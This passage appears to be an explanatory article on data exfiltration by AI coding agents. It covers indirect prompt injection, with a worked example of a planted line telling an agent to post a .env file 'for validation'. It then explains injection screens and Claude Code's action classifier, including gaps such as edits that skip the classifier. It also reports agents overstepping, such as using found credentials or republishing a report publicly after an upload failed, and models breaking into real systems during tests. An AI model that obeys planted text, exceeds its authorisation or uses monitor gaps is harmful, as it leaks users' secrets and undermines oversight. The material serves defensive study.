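# Prompt-injection screening and hard deny rules as protection against data leaks by AI coding agents

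## How a coding agent can leak data

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, runs commands and calls other tools to do programming work. It usually runs with the same permissions as the developer who started it, so it can open private source code and passwords. It also reads text that strangers wrote, and it can send data over the internet. Together these abilities make data exfiltration possible. Data exfiltration is the movement of private data to a place its owner has not approved, through an attack or by mistake.

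Two of the guardrails against such leaks rely on classifiers, models that sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable. An injection screen checks what the agent reads for instructions that an attacker has planted. A hard deny rule is a prohibition, written in ordinary prose, that a user's request cannot override. A separate model, called an action classifier, checks the agent's proposed actions against the rule before they run. Both guardrails work alongside older protections, mainly sandboxes that limit the files and networks a program can reach, and prompts that ask the user for approval.

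### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text, and a host program turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's agent. The host combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the host to take an action, such as running a command. The host carries out the action, appends the output, or tool result, to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

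Anthropic's documentation describes a short session in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent writes a one-line reply. The user wrote only one sentence. Most of what the model learned about the task came from files and command output, and all of it stayed in the prompt. Unless the host condenses older history into a summary, a line that the agent read in its second turn is still in the prompt in its fortieth.

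The host labels the parts of the prompt. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). But the labels are in the same sequence of tokens, or word fragments, as the text they mark, and the model has to learn to respect them. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers could once type commands into a web form and have the database execute them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent place to enforce such a guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

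In an experiment on a model's internal activations, how a text sounded outweighed its role label. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied it to an ordinary conversation with a small open model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly labelled, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

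### Planted instructions and stolen data

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. Unlike direct injection, where the attacker types the prompt, this requires no access to the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that applications blur the line between data and instructions when they feed retrieved text to a model, and named code repositories as one place to hide malicious instructions.

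NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that coding agents can also encounter injected instructions in malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), a project's version history, and the configuration files where developers keep standing instructions for their agents. It also lists responses from outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

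An injection does no damage if the hijacked agent can't reach anything of value. Microsoft (2025) describes data exfiltration as one of the most widely reported consequences of prompt injection, and the agent's tools are the most direct route. A tool that writes bug fixes to public repositories can also publish secrets there. Even the fact that the agent called a tool can leak one bit of information to anyone who can observe the call.

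The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the danger to a combination of three conditions:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it is exposed to untrusted content;
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An attacker needs all three, so removing any one prevents the theft. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two related terms from security engineering. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

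Ordinary programming meets Willison's conditions even when no one is careless. The private data is the code itself, plus the access tokens and login keys that developers keep on their machines, often in the folder where the agent works. The agent sometimes reads files outside that folder too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-reading tools require permission to do this in Manual mode, where the user approves actions, but not in auto mode, where a classifier does most of that reviewing.

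Every package, web page and bug report a coding agent reads is untrusted content. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, lists ways the agent can then send data out, including pushing code to a remote repository, commenting on a pull request and publishing a package, which are all routine tasks. According to the slides, the task itself often makes one of the conditions for a leak unavoidable. For example, an agent reviewing a stranger's pull request has to read untrusted content. Preventing a leak then depends on keeping secrets away from the agent or blocking the ways it can send data out.

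In a 2025 demonstration reported by Willison, the security firm PromptArmor showed that the combination works against Google's Antigravity coding tool. A poisoned web guide led the tool to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out.

### Leaks without an attacker

Theft is only part of the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action:

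- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Planted instructions redirect it.
- **A misaligned model.** The model pursues a goal of its own.

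In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging constructed a command to post it to GitHub Gist, a service for sharing snippets of code. Nobody had attacked the agent, and sharing a script is a sensible way to get help with a bug, but Anthropic treats the action as data exfiltration because the user may consider the script confidential. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the action classifier refused to allow it.

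These cases need only two of Willison's three conditions, private data and a way out, so a team could lose data this way even if its agent never read any hostile text. Whether a command leaks data also depends on where it sends the data. Pushing code to the team's private repository is routine, for example, but pushing the same code to a public one is a leak. Any guardrail that judges actions therefore needs a trust boundary, a line between destinations that count as the user's own and those that are external. By default, Anthropic draws this boundary around the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for that directory when the session starts.

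People disagree about which cause of leaks deserves the most attention. Anthropic tuned its action classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, after collecting examples of both in internal testing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) separates accidental damage from injection and worries more about injection. His concern is reasonable because an attacker, unlike an agent that makes a mistake, can study a guardrail and adapt to get past it.

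Anthropic's position on misaligned models has changed since March, when it wrote that it did not see them in practice. In September it published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models stayed on their assigned exercises throughout, so their behaviour looks more like extreme overeagerness than the pursuit of their own goals.

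### One leak, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project's tests running. The project contains a .env file, a plain text file that holds settings such as database passwords and the keys to paid online services. A setup guide in the project contains a planted instruction to post the contents of the .env file to an outside address "for validation". Anthropic uses a file with nearly this wording to explain its own design.

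The agent opens the guide as part of the job, and the line enters the prompt inside a tool result. If the model treats the line as a genuine setup step, it reads the .env file and issues a tool call to post the contents. The host program runs the call, which sends the passwords to a stranger's server. Restoring the project from a backup does not undo the leak, so the developer has to replace every password.

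The model may ignore the line. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test, in which an agent with access to a command line and a .env file was asked to summarise a web page. One model obeyed a plain planted command in 26% of attempts, and the others did so in at most 2%. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the figure rose to between 56% and 70%. Those models date from 2025 and newer ones resist better, but a developer with real passwords to protect would want protection beyond the model's own judgment.

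One of several places for a defence is the point where the agent reads the injected line. An injection screen could flag the line there, before the model acts on it. The screen would have to recognise the line as an attack, and it may not, because "for validation" makes the request sound like a chore that real projects ask for. OpenAI has observed that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests.

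When the agent tries to act, an action classifier could block the tool call. The classifier would not need the guide as input, because a request to run some tests does not call for sending passwords to an outside address. If the host required a developer's approval, the developer could refuse for the same reason.

A sandbox with egress control, which restricts where a process may send data, could block the network connection regardless of why the agent tried to make it. The developer could also have kept the secret out of the .env file beforehand. NVIDIA recommends starting the agent with few or no credentials and supplying only those the task requires, preferably as short-lived tokens from a separate program that the agent cannot read directly.

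The agent could also leak the same file without the planted line, by posting it to a public snippet service to get help with a failed database connection. The injection screen would not catch this leak, because there is no injection to find. The other protections would still have the same information to act on as before.

### Measuring protection

Two error rates describe how well a classifier does its job. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks:

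false-negative rate = harmful actions allowed ÷ all harmful actions

false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

The same ratios apply to an injection screen, with passages of text in place of actions. The false-negative rate is a share of the harmful cases, while the false-positive rate is a share of the harmless ones, and this difference matters a great deal when harm is rare. If 10,000 actions include 10 harmful ones, a classifier with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% stops nine of the harmful actions and misses one. It also blocks about 40 harmless actions, so roughly four in five of its interventions are mistaken even though both rates seem acceptable. A more lenient classifier would interrupt the developer less often but miss more harmful actions.

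The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. In their experiment, Ye and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent uploaded the file. A low rate may therefore mean that the model ignored the planted text, that a guardrail caught the result, or both, so it cannot be read as a classifier's false-negative rate. The rate also depends on which attacks are tested. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. It recorded a rate of 5.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review, a mode in which a model reviews actions. That corresponds to 42 successes in 720 attempts.

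Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic guardrail makes a leak less likely but may err in any given case, while a deterministic one always enforces its rule, however unpredictably the model behaves. Injection screens and action classifiers are probabilistic. Hard deny rules are too, because a model must still judge whether a rule applies; "hard" means only that nobody can waive the rule. Egress control and deny-lists are deterministic. A deny-list specifies tools, file paths or command patterns that the host program refuses by simple matching.

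Willison criticises probabilistic products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who can keep trying will more likely than not succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a filter that catches one version of an attack may well catch similar ones, but an attacker can choose versions that have little in common. David C therefore wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to treat filters as a way of making attacks harder.

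A deterministic rule, however, blocks only what it is written to block. A network rule that permits connections only to the company's code-hosting service will always stop the .env file from reaching the outside address, but it will also let the agent push the file to a public repository on that service. Some tasks also have no deterministic solution yet. Microsoft prefers deterministic guarantees where it can get them, but it describes deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research challenge. For now, any tool that screens what an agent reads can only estimate whether the text contains an injection.

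## Screening what the agent reads for injected instructions

An injection screen makes this estimate after a tool returns its result and before the model reads it. The best-documented screen in a coding agent is Claude Code's, which Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe.

### Claude Code's probe

When the agent asks to read the setup guide with the planted line about the .env file, Claude Code opens the guide without consulting the action classifier, because reading a project file changes nothing. The text then goes to the server, where the probe scans it before it enters the agent's context. Anthropic applies the same scan to fetched web pages, shell command output and responses from external tools, so it covers most of the ways a stranger's text can reach the agent. If the content looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to the context before the result.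 The warning is meant to make the agent treat the content with suspicion and go back to what the user asked for.

The probe removes nothing, so the planted line still reaches the agent, which has to decide what to do about it. Anthropic described the same behaviour in August 2026, and its current documentation still refers to a server-side probe that flags suspicious results before Claude reads them. Claude Code handles subagents, the helpers that a main agent gives part of a job to, similarly. Anthropic says that when the action classifier flags a subagent's finished work, the main agent still receives its report, with a security warning at the top.

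Anthropic's engineering post does not explain why the probe warns the agent instead of deleting the text. One likely reason is that a poisoned file usually contains other things the task needs. The setup guide may be the only record of how to run the project's tests, and without it the agent would have to guess. Another likely reason is that most alarms are probably false. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong et al., 2026) describes a similar approach, in which a detector triggers extra reasoning by the agent instead of blocking the text.

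The name "probe" is only weak evidence of how Anthropic built the screen. In machine learning, the word usually means a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites Anthropic's screen as a deployed example of that design. But the engineering post covers only what the probe scans and what happens after a detection, and such a screen could be built in at least two other ways.

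### Trained text classifiers

The easiest screen to add to an existing agent is a small text classifier. Developers train a language model far smaller than the agent's own, typically with a few hundred million parameters, on examples of harmless and malicious text. The classifier gives each tool result a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which a result counts as an injection. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one example.

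Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such classifiers on the sort of text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the simulated tasks in two collections, AgentDojo (office work, banking, travel and chat) and τ-bench (customer service), without a language model. These results are harmless by construction. To get malicious results, Liu planted known attacks in the simulated data, replayed the calls, and labelled as injected any result that differed from the clean run. A third collection, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

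At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged from none to more than 90% of the harmless results. PIGuard, a classifier from 2025, flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results and gave the highest possible score to a bank's message that a password had been updated. If an agent discards flagged results, a single false alarm can make it fail a task. Liu calculated that PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

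Liu then set each threshold so that 1% of harmless results in the test set raised an alarm, and measured recall, the share of injections that a screen catches. The table gives the results for five of the classifiers and two general-purpose language models that Liu prompted to do the same job.

| Screen | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
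| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team that chose its screen by the BIPIA column would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every AgentDojo injection. PIGuard's published training data explains the gap. It contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, so the BIPIA test resembles the training data, even though Liu scored PIGuard only on attacks that were absent from it. The training data also contains 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Training on those texts didn't improve detection in τ-bench, where PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results that carried an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried a new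 one.

Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent tests, and Liu found none of the tests' attacks in the training sources that could be checked. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, the same form of input that an agent's screen must handle. Neither test involves programming, however, so the results may not hold for source files and build logs. Liu advises teams to measure false alarms on their own agent's tool results, which takes little effort because it requires no attacks.

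### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can also do the screening with a suitable prompt and no special training. Liu gave each of the two models in the table the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Both models caught more than half the injections in each agent test. The best trained classifiers did better and used less compute, because the general-purpose models run seven or eight billion parameters on every tool result.

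The wording of the prompt strongly affects both recall and the false-positive rate. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested four wordings on about 10,000 harmless and malicious texts. Recall ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The wording with the highest recall cast the model as a security analyst, and with it the model flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A judge may also miss attacks that its prompt doesn't cover. With Liu's prompt, which was about actions, the Qwen model caught more than 60% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question.

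A prompted model is also vulnerable to the attacker's text, because it has to read that text to screen it. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026), a prompted Qwen3-14B looked for planted instructions by comparing the code of software tools with their descriptions. It flagged 15 of 126 harmless tools (about 12%) and missed 16 of 377 poisoned ones (about 4%). In two of the misses, the planted text partly hijacked the model, which then failed to answer in the required format. An operator can treat a malformed answer as an alarm, but a wrong answer in the right format would be harder to notice.

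### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe turns one such list into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, at the last token before the agent begins its reply. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and the function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Because the agent's model computes h anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) notes that proposals for low-compute filters against misuse rely on the same saving. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals while it runs, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out. A company that rents a closed model therefore cannot build one.

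Injection probes can score well on the AgentDojo benchmark by recognising when an injection is likely, because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool result longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained standard probes on six open models working through AgentDojo tasks and measured their AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00. They then fitted a formula to seven numbers unrelated to the models' activations, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result, and it scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

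A fairer test compares each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data and switched to a more standard fitting method. The false alarm rate fell to 17% on the twins, 11% on the look-alikes and 33% on the instructions to human readers, which they had kept out of the training data. With a stricter threshold, which only 1% of normal tool results in the training applications exceeded, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and a median of 82% in applications outside the training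 data.

Probes can still beat prompted judges. In Fomin's comparison at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, an activation-based classifier caught 68.2% of indirect injections and the best usable judge prompt caught 46.0%. But Fomin also found that activation probes can learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites this finding and raises the question of whether internal signals show that an attack has succeeded or only that one is present. The distinction matters because an agent often notices an injection and ignores it. In the unfamiliar applications, the agent had ignored most of the attacks that Kale and Vishwanath's probes missed.

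### Why most alarms are false

As with harmful actions, injections are so rare that even an excellent screen raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent service handles one million tool results, 100 of which carry an injection, and its screen has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. These figures are invented, and the screen's accuracy is optimistic, since no classifier in Liu's table comes close to 99% on all three tests.

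injections caught = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The result depends heavily on how common injections are. Kale and Vishwanath assume in their cost estimates that 1% of tool results carry an attack, which they consider high for web pages. At that rate, half of the same screen's alarms would be real. If only 100 in a million results carried an injection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real.

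If the service blocked every flagged result, it would withhold 9,999 harmless files, pages and command outputs to stop 99 attacks. In a long task where the agent reads 100 tool results, it would have a 63% chance of losing at least one if false alarms were independent. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain kinds of text, so the screen would barely affect some projects and make others unworkable.

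If a screen warns the agent instead of blocking the file, a false alarm only adds an unnecessary reminder, and the agent can still use the file. The operator can therefore set a lower threshold and catch more injections. However, the agent also still sees the 99 genuine injections, so the outcome depends on whether the model follows them despite the warning. Warnings therefore make sense when the screen raises many false alarms and the model already resists most injections. Automatic blocking needs a far more precise detector, or a user who can tolerate failed tasks. Anthropic's design is consistent with this reasoning, although the company has not given it as the reason for its choice.

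A compromise is to send flagged results to a slower, more accurate check. At one second per check, the 10,098 alarms in the example would take just under three hours of computing time. The usual probes in Kale and Vishwanath's study, at their default threshold, would have flagged 315,000 of every million tool results, which would take about 88 hours to check.

### Instructions that serve the user and instructions that don't

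Whether text is an injection depends on what the user requested, as Kale and Vishwanath's definition makes explicit, so the same sentence can be an injection in one session and a helpful direction in another. A screen that receives only the text has to use the easier test of whether the text looks like an instruction or like the attacks in the training data.

A screen can't simply flag every instruction, because it would then flag almost every README, the introductory file of a software project. READMEs consist largely of instructions to install packages, set variables and run commands, and a developer who asks the agent to get the project running wants it to follow them. Liu found that the classifier PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README passages. Tables, badges and links, rather than instructions, triggered most of these flags. Removing this formatting lowered the rate to 5.6%. Liu left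 two other classifiers out of the study because they flagged every README passage.

When a user asks the agent to summarise a security paper that quotes an injection, the quoted sentence is an instruction, and obeying it would not serve the user. But the paper's author is only showing what an injection looks like, and a screen has to use the surrounding text to recognise this. The look-alike tests suggest that this is hard. Kale and Vishwanath's improved probes flagged 11% of harmless notices in the attack format the probes were trained on, but 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats. A verbatim quotation should be harder still, because it includes the malicious request as well as the format. Blocking would stop the agent from reading such papers, along with the test files of any project that builds injection screens. A warning does little harm here, because an agent that understands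 the paper already treats the quotation as material to describe.

The hardest of these cases comes from Willison. In his hypothetical, the documentation for a third-party package instructs developers to download model files with a small helper program before they run the tests. The helper sends out all the data it can reach. The instruction appears to serve a user who wants the tests to run, and an honest project might word it identically. Only the helper's code is malicious, and the screen never examines it. Willison, writing about auto mode as a whole, doubted that any version of it could protect against this.

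Giving the screen the user's request helps in some cases, for instance by letting it accept setup commands when the user has asked for a setup, but it doesn't help in this one. Small classifiers may not be able to use the extra information. When Liu passed the user's request to Sheltron, a classifier with an undocumented slot for it, false alarms on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Even a large model with the full request would judge the download step relevant to the task, because it is relevant. To recognise the danger, the model would need facts from outside the conversation, such as who published the helper and what its code does.

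### Attackers who adapt

Liu tested screens only on fixed collections of attacks, as did Kale and Vishwanath. Liu cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that defences tested only this way fail against attackers who adapt to them. Liu therefore treats the recall figures in the table as upper bounds. This limit doesn't apply to the false-alarm rates, which don't depend on the attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, also warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security.

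Defenders of screening reply, in line with David C's view of filters, that a screen only has to make attacks harder, because other protections back it up. In Claude Code, an injection that gets past the probe must still lead the agent to propose a tool call that the action classifier accepts, and the classifier has not read the injected text. Anthropic also has some evidence that its probes help against a determined opponent. In coding tests with an automated attacker, they cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. The attacker, a program from the security firm Gray Swan, had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic does not mention that it practised against the probes, so an attacker who had tuned the text to evade them might do better.

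How much the extra effort matters depends on the kind of attack. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. Similarly, an attacker who plants text in a popular package can reach many victims with the same work of evading the screen. But repeated attempts raise the chance of discovery, and a company that runs its screen on its own servers can update it for all users at once. The argument that screening makes attacks harder is weakest for Willison's package, because its text is already what an honest project would write and the attacker needs no extra effort to disguise it.

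## Judging each action before it runs

An action classifier judges each tool call that the agent proposes, whatever text led to it, whereas an injection screen checks the text that the agent reads. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, the classifier is a second language model that handles most of the approvals a user would otherwise have to give.

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in it by default, in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider. Scripted runs, which have no user to answer questions, start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise. Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer approved it in advance.

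### One command's path through auto mode

Suppose again that a developer has asked the agent to run a project's tests, and the agent has read the setup guide with the planted line. The agent now tries to read the .env file and then run a shell command that would send the file's contents to an outside address. Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed order of checks and stops at the first one that applies.

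Claude Code checks permission rules first. Users and companies write these rules to allow particular commands, block them or require the user's approval, and Claude Code applies them by matching text, without a model. A rule that allows the project's test command lets the tests run without further review. No rule covers the upload, unless the developer has written a very broad one, such as a rule that allows every command starting with "python". Auto mode suspends such broad rules because they would let the agent run almost any code unreviewed. It keeps narrow rules, although Anthropic warns that even these can allow a destructive argument that their author did not foresee. A stricter setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, which means more waiting for the classifier.

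Claude Code then approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory, so the agent can open the .env file without involving the classifier. But it prompts the user before the first read outside the working directory, and it sends edits to protected files, such as the project's .git folder and the terminal's startup files, to the classifier. Anthropic explained in its engineering post that ordinary edits skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control and because checking them would slow down routine coding.

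The exemption for edits leaves a gap. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent stress test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. When an expected command-line tool was missing, agents often made the change by editing files instead. There were 93 such actions, 36.8% of all actions that changed something, and none of them reached the classifier. An edit cannot send data anywhere by itself, but it can cause a leak later, when someone runs or publishes the edited file. Anthropic's current rules partly address this by having the classifier block a commit or push of any change that would send secrets out of the repository once it runs.

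The upload is neither a read nor an edit, so it goes to the classifier, as do most other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and subagent launches. The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording. A chain of joined commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. The instructions also distinguish what the user authorised from what merely relates to the user's goal. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to act. A request to run some tests does not authorise sending passwords to a stranger, so the classifier should block the upload. If it does, Claude Code never runs the upload.

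### A quick filter and a slower check

The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default; at launch it ran on Sonnet 4.6. According to the engineering post, it works in two stages. The model first reads the transcript and the proposed action and answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs at once. If the answer is yes, the model gets the same input again, but with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding.

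In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The shares multiply:

final false-positive rate = share of harmless actions flagged by the filter × share of those that the slower check also blocks

0.4% ≈ 8.5% × 4.7%

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the filter flags 85, the slower check clears about 81 of them, and Claude Code blocks four. The slower check never sees harmful actions that pass the filter, and it adds to those misses by wrongly clearing some that the filter flagged. It makes sense for the filter to be the more suspicious of the two, because the slower check can correct only the filter's false alarms.

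Using two stages also saves computation. Reasoning takes many tokens, but most actions need only the first stage, which produces a single token. When the slower second stage runs, the server can reuse almost all of its earlier processing of the input, because only the last instruction has changed. A single-stage classifier would have to reason about every action or make more mistakes.

Anthropic has since begun moving the review to its own servers. In a growing number of sessions, Claude Code has the server check proposed actions as part of the request that runs the agent's model, instead of sending separate classifier requests. The description of the two stages predates this change. The server's built-in rules can also differ from those Claude Code prints on request, so a team auditing the policy can't rely on the printed list in those sessions.

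### What the classifier reads

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file where a project keeps standing instructions for the agent. It leaves out tool calls that only look something up, such as file reads and searches, as well as all tool results and everything the agent wrote in prose. In the example, the classifier receives a request to run some tests and a command that would upload a file of passwords, but not the setup guide.

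Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that it can't sway the classifier's decision. An agent trying to finish a task might write that the user approved the action earlier, or that the target belongs to the user, and a classifier that received these claims might wrongly allow the action. Because the classifier doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning, it can also catch a harmful-looking action when the model hides its reasoning. It would miss a harmless-looking action when only the model's reasoning reveals a harmful motive, and Anthropic regards monitoring that reasoning as the complementary defence for this case.

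Anthropic chose the classifier's inputs partly based on tests. The classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and let the agent's account of events influence the verdict. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

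The classifier reads the user's messages, so it can also enforce limits that a user sets in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. However, it finds the limit by rereading the transcript at every check, so the limit is lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and the summary omits the message that set it.

### The argument for hiding tool results

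Anthropic calls the removal of tool results the main defence against prompt injection at this layer. The argument has three premises:

1. Hostile text enters the agent's context through tool results, such as files, web pages and command output.
2. A classifier that never reads tool results cannot be addressed by the text in them.
3. The proposed action usually reveals the harm without them.

If all three hold, hiding the results protects the classifier from manipulation and has little downside. The .env upload is a good example because it conflicts with the user's request regardless of what prompted it.

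Hostile text can still reach the classifier through CLAUDE.md. This file usually sits in the repository, and a stranger's repository can come with one. Anthropic makes the classifier ignore any auto mode settings stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded repository could use them to add its own exceptions. It still lets the classifier read CLAUDE.md, so that a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier. A hijacked agent can also repeat an attacker's words inside a tool call, which the classifier reads. Anthropic's documentation therefore claims only that hostile content can't manipulate the classifier directly.

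The documentation also limits this claim to requests that Claude Code sends. Under server-side review, the server already has the whole conversation, including tool results, because it runs the agent's model. The protection then depends on which parts of the conversation the server passes to the classifier.

The premise that actions reveal harm is the weakest of the three. Willison pointed out at launch that auto mode's default exceptions let the agent install the packages listed in a project's requirements. If an attacker has compromised one of those packages and the list doesn't specify exact versions, a routine installation brings in the malicious code. This had happened to LiteLLM, a Python package, that same morning. As in Willison's example of the malicious helper program, the command looks routine and the harm is in the downloaded code, so reading the tool results might not help either.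 He would rather rely on a sandbox, whose limits are deterministic.

### What the classifier loses

The main drawback of hiding tool results is that the classifier can't trace where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent lists the jobs on a shared computing cluster, then tries to cancel job abc123. The list is a tool result, so the classifier can't check whether the agent found the identifier there or made it up. Anthropic says it accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to injection.

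With leaks, the value in question is usually a destination. If an honest project guide tells developers to upload test reports to an outside service, the agent's upload looks much the same to the classifier as one to an address that an attacker planted. The safe response is to block both, but this annoys the honest project's developers until they name the service themselves or list it as trusted. The classifier also may see only the command that starts a script, not its code, if the script was already in the repository. It can read a script that the agent wrote because the text appears in an earlier tool call.

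Claude Code makes up for some of this by collecting facts itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it checks the repository for such work and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also added a check on whether a push or pull request is going to a public, private or trusted destination. These facts help the classifier and give an attacker little room to plant instructions, because they consist of a few fixed categories.

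When the missing value matters and Claude Code can't supply such a fact, the rules may require the classifier to block the action. For example, the classifier blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value isn't in the transcript. The agent can rerun the command with the actual path written out, so that the classifier can judge it. This takes one more attempt but keeps the tool results hidden from the classifier.

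### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

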